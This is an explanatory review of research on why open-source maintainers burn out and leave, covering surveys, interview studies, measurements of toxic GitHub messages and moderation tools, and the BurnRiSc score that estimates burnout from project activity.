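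The 551 people who didn't reply may have left for different reasons. Somebody who is sick of open source may not want to answer an email about it, and a new job is easier to mention to a stranger than exhaustion. But this bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. For lack of support to have been a factor in most of the 702 departures, about six in ten of those who didn't reply would have had to leave partly because of it, compared with one in ten of those who did.

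### What predicted leaving

To check people's explanations against their records, the researchers built a survival model, which estimates how different circumstances affect the rate at which people leave. They compared 103 people who had stopped with 103 who had stayed active, using GitHub records and online CVs. In this kind of model, known as a Cox model, a person's risk of leaving at time t is

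h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that everyone shares, and each x is a characteristic such as a recent job change. The hazard ratio for a yes-or-no characteristic is exp(b). A ratio of 2 means people who have the characteristic leave at twice the rate of otherwise similar people who don't.

Starting or ending a job or a course in the past year had a hazard ratio of 2.48 for quitting. Because this effect varies in the model with when people worked, the figure applies only to those who worked more on nights and weekends. For the office-hours group, the estimate is 2.48 × 0.55, or about 1.4, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. So a job change may matter a good deal to volunteers too, even though they mentioned it less.

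Contributors who worked more during office hours were also more likely to leave, perhaps because paid contributors stop when their employer's needs change. More active contributors left less often, as did those on more popular projects.

The popularity result doesn't easily fit the simple explanation that more users lead to more departures. Popular projects bring more recognition, which could offset the extra requests. People who can't bear the attention may also leave before they have been active long enough to be included in the study.

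Above-average support work had a hazard ratio of 1.43, which wasn't statistically significant. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to more than a doubling. The measure is also crude, because it captures the share of a person's activity that went into issues and pull requests, not how many requests arrived or how unpleasant they were.

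### Leaving a scientific project

Scientific software is a closer match for research tools, because the people who write it often need it for their own work. *Advancing Sustainable Communities in Scientific OSS* (Sun, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a replication study, surveyed former contributors to Astropy, a collection of 51 astronomy packages. Each of the 292 people invited got the question, "Why did you stop contributing after [contribution date]?" Eighty replied, or 27%, though the paper prints 23%.

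Fifty-three people said their focus had shifted, by far the most common reason. Some had moved to another research topic, and others had graduated, changed careers or left academia. Fifteen thought the software was stable and already met their needs. Nine had only a one-off reason to contribute. Six mentioned a lack of scientific or programming knowledge, two preferred another project, and one, a co-founder, left after a disagreement over the project's direction. The paper has no category for burnout or users' demands.

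These answers fit people's reasons for joining. Fifty-two had contributed because they needed the software for their own research, study or hobby, and once they no longer needed it, they had little reason to stay. Staying also did little for their academic careers. Eight respondents wanted universities to give more credit for such work, and one said that developing scientific software has "a negative impact on the scientific career". In the job demands–resources model, this lack of credit is a shortage of resources rather than an excess of demands.

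However, the study is weak evidence about maintainers. Sun and colleagues counted people as having left if they had at least one accepted commit and then went 100 days without another, so the study groups people who fixed one bug with people who founded a package. They also required people to be active in other open-source projects, which excluded anyone who had given up open source altogether. Miller and colleagues instead looked for people who had stopped all public work on GitHub, so they missed anyone who abandoned one exhausting project but carried on elsewhere.

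### Life changes or user demands?

Life changes explain more departures than user demands do. In Tidelift's late-2022 survey, twice as many people cited other priorities as cited demands from users. New jobs and changes of role were the most common reasons in Miller and colleagues' study, and changes of focus were the most common in Astropy. *Open source maintainers* (Ramaswami, 2023) reports that contributors in a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers often left because of other personal or professional commitments. These studies have different flaws, so their agreement that life changes rank above user demands is fairly convincing, even if the exact percentages aren't.

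The figures for user demands understate how common burnout is, because people can burn out for other reasons. One maintainer told Tidelift they were heading for burnout because they had more ideas than time to carry them out. But Miranda Heath, writing for the Open Source Pledge, lists toxic behaviour among the main causes of burnout, alongside the struggle to make a living.

Life changes and demands are also harder to separate than the survey categories imply. A new job leaves less time for maintenance, but the effect depends on the workload. Suppose a new job cuts the capacity of two maintainers from 20 requests a week to 15 each. For the one who receives 10 requests a week, the average wait in the simple queue rises from 0.7 days to 1.4, which hardly anyone would notice. For the one who receives 16, the backlog grows without limit. Both could truthfully say that a new job left them less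 time, but only the second has a serious problem, caused by the job and the requests together. Miller and colleagues didn't test whether job changes are riskier for people with more support work, so we can't tell from their model how often this happens.

"Lost interest" is ambiguous too. Cynicism and mental distance are part of burnout, so some people who ticked "lost interest" may have been describing burnout. Tidelift didn't publish how many respondents chose both. With 51% citing lost interest and 44% citing burnout, the number could be anywhere from zero to everyone who cited burnout.

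Even without overload, a project with one or two maintainers is vulnerable when one takes a new job. A handover can save the project, as when the original developer of PyVo, an astronomy package, took a job that left no time for it and passed it to people in the Astropy community. But in late 2022, only 14% of Tidelift's respondents had a succession plan for most or all of their projects.

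## What maintainers describe in interviews

Interviews can show what happened before a maintainer quit, which surveys rarely do beyond counting how many people say they left because of a new job or lost interest. In a common account, the maintainer enjoyed building the project, but as the users multiplied, the work became mostly answering and organising people. Some maintainers carried on long after they stopped enjoying it because they felt responsible for those users.

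### Whom the researchers heard from

Geiger and colleagues interviewed 37 current and former maintainers in 2019 and 2020. The median interview lasted 55 minutes. They found participants through their own contacts, conferences, Twitter, cold emails and other interviewees. Using grounded theory, they labelled statements in the transcripts and built themes from the labels. Interviewees could then comment on the transcripts and findings.

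Linåker, Link and Lumbard (2024), in *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure*, interviewed ten maintainers of nine projects. They mainly wanted projects with one or two maintainers. The paper's table lists eight of the ten interviewees as working on such projects, though its text says seven. Two researchers separately labelled each transcript paragraph as a challenge, an effect or a possible remedy, then resolved their disagreements together, which makes the results less dependent on one person's reading. One of them later grouped the passages into themes. But the researchers wrote their questions to examine a claim they already held, that more labour would ease projects' difficulties. Although they also wrote questions to test objections to that claim, it is unsurprising that they found labour to be central.

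Miranda Heath, a psychologist, drew on academic research, pieces that open-source developers had published, and her own conversations with developers. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* reports that there were 57 published pieces and seven conversations. Most of her evidence is therefore what people chose to say in public, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to write about them. Heath acknowledges that most of the material also came from white men. Sentry, a software company, funded the work through the Open Source Pledge, which campaigns for companies to pay maintainers. Paying developers is one of Heath's main recommendations, and although the funding is no reason to reject it, the recommendation needs support from other sources.

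None of these studies can show how common burnout is. Geiger and colleagues concentrated on widely used projects that had started with volunteers, so their results may not apply to small or company-run projects. Interviews also depend on memory. People who left angrily may remember the early years as worse than they were, and people who still run a project have a reason to see the work as bearable. Diaries kept at the time would be a useful check, as Geiger and colleagues suggest.

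### From writing code to running an organisation

At first, a maintainer can do nearly everything alone. Geiger and colleagues found that as the project grows, there is more work and also new kinds of work. Somebody has to write rules for contributors, settle disputes, organise events, coordinate with related projects and raise money. One interviewee spent much of their free time, including evenings and weekends, on user support.

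Maintainers described refusing contributions as one of the hardest parts of their work. A contributor may have followed every rule and worked hard on a feature that the maintainers had already decided against. The maintainer then has to protect the project without humiliating someone who meant well. Geiger and colleagues call this emotional labour, meaning the work of managing other people's feelings, and their interviewees found it especially draining.

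Automated tests take over some of this work. One interviewee noticed that contributors accept a correction from a computer but get grumpy when a person makes the same one. When the researchers asked how to avoid burnout, several people mentioned automated testing first. One of them hadn't updated some packages in over two years, because an email would arrive if anything broke. But somebody has to write the tests, and running them can cause delays too. In 2017, the Rust programming language needed more than 126,000 test runs for each proposed change, and contributors sometimes waited days for a result.

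Interviewees whose projects had enough money to employ several people full-time programmed less and spent more time on fundraising and management. Funders often paid only for new features, not upkeep. One academic felt obliged to keep winning grants because employees' livelihoods depended on them.

Geiger and colleagues use "scalar labor" for the work of expanding a project's capacity, such as recruiting helpers. When users multiply and nobody has done that work, the project accumulates "scalar debt". One interviewee called the result "catastrophic success".

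The backlog is hard to clear because the person who must train helpers is already behind. If training a helper takes five hours a week for eight weeks, and the helper then saves the maintainer four hours a week, the maintainer falls 40 hours further behind during training and needs another ten weeks to recover them. If the helper leaves before then, the maintainer has lost time overall. Maintainers can therefore have good reason to put off recruiting in any given week, even though doing so for a year can be disastrous.

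### Heath's six causes

Heath, in *Burnout in Open Source*, names six factors that contribute to burnout:

1. Difficulty getting paid. Developers feel exploited when companies profit from their work and give nothing back, and psychologists associate unfair treatment with burnout.
2. Workload and time. Many developers work a "double shift", with a full-time job followed by hours of maintenance, which leaves less time for sleep, friends and family.
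3. Unrewarding work. Triage and review offer less of the creative pleasure that drew people to programming. Pay or thanks could make up for that, but maintainers often get neither.
4. Toxic behaviour. Some users make demands or insult maintainers, and the public setting can add humiliation.
5. Hyper-responsibility. Maintainers who believe that everything depends on them may ignore signs that they need to slow down.
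6. Pressure to prove oneself. Developers may judge their worth by followers, stars and contribution counts, or fear losing their standing in a well-known project.

The sixth factor has less support than the others. *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities*, a forum post, agrees with the list but marks that item as doubtful. Heath herself left it out of the five factors she announced for her session at Open Source Summit Europe (2026).

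These causes can strengthen one another. Without pay, a developer needs another job, so the same amount of maintenance takes up more of their remaining time. Unpaid work is also less rewarding if it isn't enjoyable in itself. In a 2026 conference talk, Heath describes a "burnout death spiral" that begins with hostility:

- Hostile messages wear maintainers down, and exhausted people find it harder to control their tempers, so some become rude themselves.
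- Rudeness drives newcomers away and makes issues take longer to resolve, which increases the workload of those who remain.
- Companies and governments see a hostile community as a risky investment, so it becomes harder to get paid.
- Overworked and unpaid maintainers are more likely to burn out, and the conflict gets worse.

Each step is plausible, and Heath cites research for several of them. But she put the spiral together from separate findings, some about other kinds of work, and didn't follow any one project through every step. She also treats Tidelift's 60% as people who considered quitting open source altogether, rather than just quitting one project.

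Heath infers that relieving one cause should help with the others, and pay is the obvious place to start. The interviews partly support this. One maintainer told Linåker and colleagues that being an employee with social benefits takes stress levels "way down". Another warned that even people who earn money from their projects struggle to keep the work within reasonable hours. Donations are rarely large enough to make a difference. One maintainer received about $100 a month, and others called such sums "coffee money", though many valued them as a sign of thanks.

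Payment can also reduce a maintainer's control. Heath warns that a single powerful funder could make burnout worse, because people with a lot of responsibility and little freedom are at particular risk. Regular pay from several sources would partly avoid this problem, but would require more of the fundraising and administration that Geiger and colleagues' interviewees complained about.

### Why an unanswered issue causes guilt

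Volunteers can leave an issue unanswered, usually without consequences for themselves, but many feel guilty about it. In *What it feels like to be an open-source maintainer*, Lawson (2017) compares his backlog to a few hundred people waiting patiently outside his door. He may be tired or want a weekend with his family, but GitHub's notifications page is a constant reminder of the queue. When he opens the door, the first person is well-meaning but confused, and has pasted in badly formatted code.

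Their patience may make the guilt worse, because it's easier to turn away somebody who is rude than somebody who has waited politely.

Maintainers also set themselves deadlines. Some of Geiger and colleagues' interviewees felt obliged to acknowledge an issue, though not to do what it asked. For some that meant within 24 or 48 hours, while others thought a week or more was acceptable. The choice of deadline matters a great deal when a project is nearly at capacity. In the simple queue described earlier, a maintainer might get 19 requests a week, be able to handle 20, and reply to each only on finishing it. That maintainer would miss a 48-hour deadline about three times in four, but a one-week deadline only a little more than one time in three. Two maintainers with the same backlog could therefore feel very differently about how well they're doing.

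Some of the pressure comes from maintainers themselves. Linåker and colleagues distinguish users' explicit expectations from a maintainer's own sense of responsibility, which may grow with the number of users even if nobody complains. Heath says many developers see coding as a craft and find it hard to separate criticism of their code from criticism of themselves. One person Geiger and colleagues interviewed said that notifications mean "you're constantly reminded of the things that you're not doing."

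The consultant Sumana Harihareswara, in a discussion among maintainers, listed early signs of burnout that included anxiety about saying no and resentment when a GitHub email arrives. A maintainer could have both and still answer every issue on time, so outsiders would see nothing wrong.

### Why people stay after the enjoyment has gone

Some people keep maintaining software that they no longer need. The sole maintainer of a program for private network connections told Linåker and colleagues that they didn't always want to spend their free time on it, particularly as they didn't use it themselves. If that person eventually quits, a survey might record "lost interest" or "other priorities". Either answer would be true but would leave out the time they spent maintaining the program without much interest.

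Responsibility is one reason maintainers stay. One quoted by Heath asked, "if I leave who will do this?" Heath distinguishes responsibility to users, to colleagues or employees, and to the values of open source, which can conflict. She gives the example of the creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, who laid off most of his staff when revenue fell. He then declined a request to make the documentation easier for language models to read, because the documentation helped sell the paid products that funded the remaining jobs. Some people accused him of betraying open source.

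Identity is another reason maintainers keep going. One developer in Heath's material described mixing with influential people in the industry and feeling compelled to continue so as not to lose a place in the project's GitHub organisation. By leaving, that person would have lost status and acquaintances as well as a hobby.

The work can still be rewarding. The programmer who blogs as burntsushi writes that a single kind comment can brighten a day, and that helping one person can make sharing the code feel worthwhile. Several of Geiger and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that a few kind words made a big difference. But burntsushi adds that negative comments nearly always far outnumber positive ones, as is natural when a developer invites strangers to report problems. This imbalance helps explain how the same person can find maintenance both rewarding and exhausting.

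How maintainers felt about requests also depended on who was asking. Geiger and colleagues' interviewees were glad to help teachers, and one gave priority to contributors from related projects who were trying to fix a real bug. They resented similar work for large technology companies that gave nothing back, and one had met the same attitude among academic researchers. Some maintainers had hoped to help people who couldn't afford commercial software. They became disillusioned or burned out when they found that companies were using their software to cut costs, a problem that a lighter workload wouldn't have solved.

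### Refusing most requests

Jeff Geerling, who maintains more than 200 projects, deals with the pressure by ignoring most of it. In *Saying 'No' to burnout as an open source maintainer* (Geerling, 2020), he explains that a project must either earn him money or serve his own needs. He gives projects that don't earn money at most a couple of hours a month. If he isn't using a project for paid work, he usually doesn't read its issues until an automated test fails, or until a financial supporter or a contributor he knows contacts him.

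In an earlier post, Geerling wrote that he had five to ten hours a week for just over 160 projects, or two to four minutes each if he had divided the time equally. He used to review every issue monthly, then quarterly. By the time he had more than 1,500 open issues, he was reviewing only those for the more prominent projects, once or twice a year. When he wrote *The burden of an Open Source maintainer*, he was getting 50 to 100 project emails on an average day and judged about one in ten worth a personal follow-up.

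In *Just Say No*, Geerling writes that "Every 'Yes' is a loan you have to pay off." Accepting a feature commits him to maintaining it, so he would rather disappoint somebody at the start. Heath found that developers who avoid burnout take a similar approach. They ignore bug reports that lack a short example reproducing the fault, and put no more effort into reviewing code than its author put into writing it.

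Refusal protects the maintainer but leaves users somewhat worse off. Geerling encourages people to make their own copy of a project and fix it there, which gets one user working again but doesn't repair the version everybody else installs. His approach suits a large collection of mostly small projects, but it would be riskier for one library that many people depend on, unless somebody else is checking for serious faults.

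### Why a successor is hard to find

Most contributors don't want to become maintainers. Linåker and colleagues' interviewees described people who fix the one thing they need and move on, and one maintainer had stopped worrying about it. A project dating from 1996 listed 39 committers but had only one maintainer, who thought its old, complicated C code put people off. Users may also assume that a long-established project has all the help it needs, so reliable software can have particular trouble attracting a new maintainer.

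Heath criticises the "bus factor", the number of people a project could lose before it failed, because it treats developers as interchangeable. A team may include several people who could take over, yet leave everything to its most experienced member because that's easiest. That member may not trust the others with important work, so they never get the practice that would earn that trust. Heath recommends mentoring, which addresses both problems but takes up the expert's time.

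Handing over a project too quickly is dangerous. Geiger and colleagues heard about a sole maintainer who no longer had enough time for a project and gladly accepted a stranger's offer to help. The new co-maintainer added code that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and kept the proceeds.

Good documentation makes a handover easier. The maintainer of the 1996 project had tried to write everything down and avoid having special knowledge or access. They expected that if they left suddenly, the project would survive after "some sort of bump in the road". But a successor would still have to volunteer, and so far the project had only one maintainer.

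## Studies of demanding and hostile messages

Researchers can read messages in public issues and pull requests as well as ask maintainers about them. By most counts, fewer than 1% of these messages are toxic, meaning rude, insulting, hostile or demeaning, and people outside the project write most of the toxic ones. One form of toxicity is entitlement, in which a user demands free work as though it were owed. None of the studies below shows that toxic messages make maintainers leave, though some people who left say this is why.

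### Finding toxic issues automatically

Toxic threads are too rare to find by reading at random. Raman, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Stress and Burnout in Open Source*, read 300 random GitHub issues and found no toxic threads. They also searched for issues that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and for threads in which someone had objected to another person's "attitude". Of the 386 threads these searches produced, 167 contained at least one toxic comment.

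The researchers trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two kinds of examples, on half of these threads and tested it on the other half. The best version combined existing politeness and toxicity scores. Ordinary programming terms, such as "killing" a process, can make a harmless comment score as toxic. So whenever the program flagged a comment, it replaced words typical of software writing with a neutral filler and scored the comment again.

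In the test, 75% of what the program flagged was toxic, but it found only 35% of the toxic material. On random GitHub issues, only half of what it flagged was toxic.

The researchers then ran it on 1.7 million issues from 2012 to 2018, and it flagged about six in every 1,000. If half of those were false alarms, three were toxic. If it caught only 35% of toxic issues, the true rate would be nearly nine per 1,000. This correction is rough because the 35% comes from threads chosen for being heated, but a rate between three and nine per 1,000 seems reasonable.

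The rate fell over the period and was lower in projects with many corporate contributors than in popular projects without corporate ties. Raman and colleagues suspect that the growing number of corporate projects helped lower the overall rate.

### What the messages say and who writes them

Courtney Miller, who led the 2019 survey of people who stopped contributing, later studied the content of toxic messages with another team. *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) analyses 100 toxic issues, 20 from each of five searches. Two searches used Raman's program, one on opening posts and one on later comments. The other three looked for mentions of a code of conduct, threads locked as too heated, and deleted issues. Most of the issues these searches found weren't toxic. Even among the threads locked as too heated, the team judged about three quarters harmless.

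They classified the first toxic comment in each issue, sometimes under several types:

- 55 were insulting, and 37 of those insults were aimed at people rather than code.
- 25 were entitled.
- 23 were unprofessional, such as crude jokes or abuse that the writer directed at themselves.
- 21 were arrogant, talking down to someone from a position of supposed authority.
- 17 were trolling, with no constructive purpose.

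Repeat issue reporters, who had opened issues before but had no public code contributions, wrote 39 of the comments. Project members wrote 19, experienced developers from other projects 16, and new accounts 13. Another 12 came from accounts that no longer existed. Project members included anyone who had ever contributed code to the project, so some of those 19 comments may have come from people with no authority over it. Members were usually reacting to a demand or complaint, and their language tended to be milder.

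The most common trigger was software that didn't work (34 issues). Politics or beliefs about open source, often hostility to Microsoft, set off 31, and technical disagreements set off 22. Six issues referred to past dealings with the project. The paper's title comes from one of these six, in which a user opened a new issue to complain about the response time on another.

None of the entitled comments came from the less popular projects, which supplied 17 of the 100 issues. At the sample's overall rate, about four of those 17 issues would have contained entitled comments. Miller and colleagues suggest that people expect less of small projects.

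A 2016 bug report about AngularJS, a framework for building web applications, shows how this classification works. The user described the fault, explained how to reproduce it and listed the affected version. Where the form asked why the change mattered, the user complained of having waited two years for the feature, "and it still cant get it right?!?!" Raman and colleagues use the report to illustrate an aggressive or entitled tone. In the 2022 scheme, it would probably be coded as follows:

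| Category | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Entitled | Treats a free feature as overdue |
| Severe language | No | Contains no swearing |
| Target | The project | Doesn't name or address a person |
| Trigger | Failed use of the software | Reports a fault |
| Position | Opening post | Appears in the original report |
| Author | Unknown | The account no longer exists |

A contributor replied to the user's report by asking, "What kind of attitude is that?" and pointing out that the user had had two years to send a fix. Without that reply, a search for hostile words would probably have missed the report. The project labelled the fault a bug, so dismissing the report because of its tone would have meant ignoring a real problem.

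In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, Imran and Sarker (2025) used two detectors to pick out 203 bug discussions from 100 popular projects, and judged 81 of them toxic. Someone from outside the project wrote the first toxic comment in 56 of these. In 17 of the 81, users thought a bug was critical but maintainers had dismissed it or hadn't dealt with it promptly.

### Toxicity in pull requests

The largest of these studies covers pull requests, where the person writing has usually done some work for the project. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, collected 101.5 million comments from 2,828 GitHub projects. Their detector, ToxiCR, which was trained on code review comments, flagged about 756,000 of the comments, or 0.74%. The researchers checked 600 of the flagged comments by hand and agreed that 532 were toxic, which makes ToxiCR much more reliable than Raman's program.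 In a separate test on discussions from locked issues, ToxiCR found 87% of the toxic material.

More than half of the 532 comments contained profanity, and only 17 were entitled. The three studies that classified toxic messages give very different figures for entitlement:

| Study | Toxic messages classified | Insulting | Entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 100 issues | 55% | 25% |
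| Imran and Sarker | 81 bug discussions | 22% | 17% |
| Sarker and colleagues | 532 pull request comments | 17% | 3% |

The 2022 study took only 20 of its 100 issues from a search for locked threads, so Sarker and colleagues are wrong to attribute the gap between 25% and 3% to its having looked only at locked issues. A more likely reason is that people file issues when they want someone else to do the work, while people who send pull requests have written the code themselves. ToxiCR may also miss politely worded demands. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what users write in issues, but the 25% isn't a reliable rate for GitHub either, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied sample.

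With other characteristics held equal, each extra month of age multiplied a project's odds of being in the high-toxicity group, rather than the low one, by 1.009, or by about 1.7 over five years. This doesn't show that projects become more toxic as they age, because the researchers measured toxicity over each project's whole life. Older projects therefore include more comments from the early years, when Raman's program found higher rates of toxicity across GitHub.

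Pull requests that took longer to review were more likely to contain toxic comments, especially in the busiest projects. Sarker and colleagues think delay frustrates people, which is plausible, but an argument can also prolong a review, and a controversial change could cause both. They advise maintainers to review promptly and reply politely when they can't. This would reduce hostility only if delay causes it, and an overloaded maintainer would struggle to follow the advice.

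Earlier research found that women and newcomers were frequent targets of hostile behaviour, but neither group had higher odds of receiving toxic comments in this study. In the least active projects, the odds for women were about half those for men. This is weak evidence that women face less hostility, because software guessed people's gender from names and photographs, and could do so for only three quarters of users. The measured risk would also look lower if women hid their gender or avoided hostile projects. And some of the earlier studies looked at harsh criticism and conflict during code review, which needn't involve the swearing that made up most of this sample.

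Newcomers to medium and busy projects were also less likely than others to write toxic comments. The 2025 study counts anyone who hasn't yet had a pull request accepted by the project as a newcomer, even if they have used GitHub for years. The toxic new accounts in the 2022 study were new to GitHub itself. The 2025 study also found that people with newer GitHub accounts were more likely to write toxic comments, so the two studies partly agree.

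### Why a rate below 1% can still matter

A maintainer reads far more issues than any one user, and so sees more toxic ones. Suppose six in every 1,000 issues are toxic. A user who takes part in five discussions a year would see a toxic one about every 33 years. A maintainer who receives 20 issues a week and reads them all would see about six toxic ones among the year's 1,040. Someone who read all 9,471 of Godot's issues from 2018 would have seen about 57, or more than one a week. If the rate were three per 1,000, that total would be 28, and at nine per 1,000 it would be 85.

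These are averages, and toxicity varies a lot between projects. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) compared projects with few issues but much toxicity to projects with many issues but little toxicity. The median number of administrators was one in the first group and 23 in the second. The groups probably differed in many other ways, so adding administrators might not reduce toxicity, but a sole administrator has nobody to share the unpleasant messages with.

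Some people also encounter toxicity much more often than others. In the same study, 16 users each took part in at least ten toxic discussions, and together they appeared in a quarter of the 946 discussions. The researchers checked whether these users had written toxic comments or tried to moderate them, because someone who often steps in to calm arguments will meet a lot of hostility without causing any.

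Toxic messages also take up time. In 93 of the 100 issues in the 2022 study, somebody visibly reacted, even if only by closing or locking the issue. Maintainers often replied patiently and tried to work out whether there was a real problem behind the abuse.

### Do hostile messages make people leave?

Papers on toxicity in open source often say that it drives contributors away. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications Using Psycholinguistics* (Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee, 2024), for example, states that studies have shown toxic behaviour "can cause contributors to leave". The message studies described here don't test this. The 2022 study defines toxicity partly as language likely to make someone leave a discussion, so its researchers judged the likely effect of messages and did not observe whether anyone left. Leaving one discussion is also much less serious than leaving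 a project.

Miller and colleagues chose not to contact the people involved, because asking about toxic messages could bring back unpleasant memories. As a result, they couldn't measure harm reliably. They do cite individual accounts, including one from a leader in the Perl programming community who resigned in 2021 and described continuous bullying and "significant emotional distress". Such accounts are good evidence of why one person left, but not of how often hostility drives people away, or whether others with the same workload and fewer hostile messages would have stayed.

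Even a strong statistical association between toxic messages and maintainers' departures would be hard to interpret. An overloaded maintainer replies late, which annoys users, and may later quit because of the workload, so the hostility would come before the departure without causing it. Someone who has already begun to withdraw may also answer more slowly and attract more complaints. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) cites work by Jamieson, Yamashita and Foong on predicting contributor turnover from discussions of values in GitHub issues, but even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that the discussions made anyone leave.

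The same difficulty affects claims that toxicity slows repairs. Imran and Sarker found that 29% of toxic bug issues were linked to a pull request, compared with 36% and 40% of issues in two earlier studies of other samples, and concluded that toxicity makes a fix less likely. Maintainers may well avoid unpleasant threads, but users also get angry about bugs that have gone unfixed for years. One comment in the sample complained that a bug was nearly five years old.

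A better test would follow maintainers over time and compare those with similar workloads and response times who received different amounts of hostility. It is reasonable to think that toxic messages contribute to some departures, but without such a study there is no good estimate of how many.

### Moderation and bots

Maintainers can close or lock a hostile thread, or try to talk to the person. In the 2022 sample, maintainers or others tried to continue the discussion in 58 of the 100 issues. The discussion turned constructive in 32 and became more toxic in 19. Locking a thread usually ended the dispute, and people mostly stopped replying after maintainers referred them to the code of conduct. But the maintainers chose how to respond, so these outcomes can't show which response works best.

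For *Nip it in the Bud* (2023), Hsieh, Kim and colleagues interviewed 14 maintainers and moderators from ten projects about how they handle conflict. Interviewees hid comments or banned people after clear abuse, and mediated when contributors had misunderstood each other. They also tried to prevent trouble with early warnings and issue templates. They preferred to explain the rules politely to people who hadn't meant any harm. One interviewee considered polite correction the most effective response, but didn't always have the energy for it and sometimes replied with hostility.

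Six of the ten projects had designated moderators. One very large project had eight to ten, of whom five or six were regularly active. Moderators take some of the work away from people who write code, but one moderator reported taking repeated breaks because of burnout. A project with two maintainers would struggle to staff a moderation team.

Bots could in principle take over the first response. Sentiment Bot, for example, answers comments it classifies as toxic with a prepared message and a link to the code of conduct. One project had a good experience with it, although it once reacted to the founder for calling one of the project's own features rubbish. Interviewees worried about false alarms and about passive-aggressive comments that a bot would miss. Their concern about false alarms seems justified. If a bot used Raman's program on ordinary issues, about half of its warnings would go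 to people who had done nothing wrong. With ToxiCR on pull requests, about one in nine would.

The study shows what moderators do and what they think of bots. It didn't test whether any of these methods reduces hostility or keeps maintainers from quitting.

### Making thanks easier to send

Another approach is to make thanks as easy to send as complaints, since satisfied users usually have no reason to visit a project's page. In *Hug Reports*, Khadpe, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested an add-on for a popular code editor that puts a button beside each line of code that uses someone else's package. With a couple of clicks, a user can thank the people who made the package and add a personal note.

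Eighteen users tried it for three weeks and sent 107 thanks, 23 of them with notes. The researchers had encouraged them to send at least two on each day they wrote code, so people might send fewer without prompting. The team then identified up to 20 recent contributors for each item users had thanked, and emailed 550 people in all.

Only 26 answered the survey. Fourteen felt more positive than usual after the message, 11 felt no different, and one felt worse, apparently because the thanks seemed too generic. Most said they rarely received appreciation. Some felt awkward about being thanked for projects they had contributed little to, a drawback of sending one user's thanks to 20 people.

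The results suggest that people enjoy being thanked, but those who liked the message were probably more likely to reply. Many recipients may also have had no authority over the project and no queue of complaints. Half of those who answered had been involved for less than a year. The researchers measured reactions to only one email, so the results don't show whether regular thanks would help a tired maintainer continue.

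## Looking for burnout in public project records

GitHub records when people work, how much they do and what they write. Researchers have searched these records for signs that someone is burned out or about to leave. In a small test of the most direct method, BurnRiSc, most contributors' scores rose before they disclosed their burnout. But if projects used it on maintainers in general, most of its warnings could well be false, and it doesn't work on young projects.

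### How BurnRiSc works

Sanko and colleagues published BurnRiSc in September 2026 as a substitute for questionnaires, which burned-out people may not answer and which can't recover how somebody felt years ago. Like the Oldenburg inventory, it treats burnout as a combination of exhaustion and disengagement. It looks for seven signals of each in a person's commits, pull requests, reviews and comments:

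| Exhaustion | Disengagement |
|---|---|
| More activity outside the person's usual hours | Fewer commits |
| Slower merging of pull requests | Fewer code reviews |
| Phrases similar to "completely drained" | Phrases similar to "you decide" |
| Flatter emotional tone | More negative tone |
| Less energetic wording | More "I" and less "we" |
| Less varied vocabulary | More pull requests refused |
| Fewer new words | More pull requests left open |

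BurnRiSc compares people only with their own past, so somebody who has always worked at night doesn't look exhausted for that reason. Each month, it processes the signals as follows:

1. It ranks the signal's current value against all the person's earlier months.
2. It ranks the signal's trend over four months in the same way.
3. It averages the two ranks and smooths the result, so that one odd month doesn't count for much.
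4. It converts the smoothed value x into a signal score, 1 / (1 + exp(−8(x − 0.65))).
5. It takes a weighted average of the seven exhaustion scores and another of the seven disengagement scores. The mean of these two is the monthly burnout risk score, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a contributor does a larger share of their work at night than in 90% of earlier months, and the trend ranks above 70% of earlier trends. Without smoothing, x is 0.8 and the signal score is 0.77. In a typical month, when x is 0.5, the score is 0.23.

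Sanko and colleagues used 68 contributors from ten repositories to set the weights. Ten contributors had publicly said they were burned out, twelve had sharply reduced their activity, and the other 46 had done neither. They used a computer to search for the weights that best separated the groups' median peak scores, with a penalty for extreme weights. Off-hours activity and commit volume had the largest weights, averaging 2.7 and 2.4 across four versions of the fitting. Exhausted language followed at 1.3, while code reviews and refused pull requests had weights of about 0.09.

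Ten disclosures are very few for fitting fourteen weights. Sanko and colleagues added the twelve activity collapses to help, but their own formula cancels them out. It maximises

(collapse median − comparison median) + (disclosure median − collapse median),

which is just the disclosure median minus the comparison median. The collapses helped set the threshold for a warning, but the weights still depend on ten people who disclosed burnout.

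### How well it did

BurnRiSc flags someone whose score stays above 0.412 for at least three months in a row. Six of the ten disclosures came 6 to 15 months after such a flag. Sanko and colleagues also counted a person's highest score if it passed the threshold in the two years before disclosure, which raised the total to eight. Of the 46 comparison contributors, 11 (24%) crossed the threshold at some point.

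The paper also reports that, without the two-year limit, all ten disclosures followed a high score. But the last flags for the remaining two people came 40 and 52 months beforehand, too early to be useful warnings. Of the 17 sustained flags the ten people received, seven came in the two years before disclosure, seven came earlier and three came afterwards. Some of the flags outside those two years may reflect burnout that the person never mentioned, but nobody has checked.

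Counting peak scores also gives BurnRiSc an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because nobody can know that a score is someone's lifetime peak until later. A project could instead act on any single month above the threshold, but it would get more false alarms.

The results are also likely to be too optimistic because Sanko and colleagues chose the weights and threshold using the same people they tested. When they refitted the weights without each disclosed case in turn, seven of the ten still scored above 80% of the comparison group. That is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the score would give a timely warning. Even if the ten were a random sample, eight successes out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%.

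The researchers found these people by searching GitHub for words such as "tired" and "burnout", so they weren't a random sample. The third-strongest signal is based on similar language, so BurnRiSc may work better on people who write about being tired than on those who don't. How well it detects burnout in the second group is unknown.

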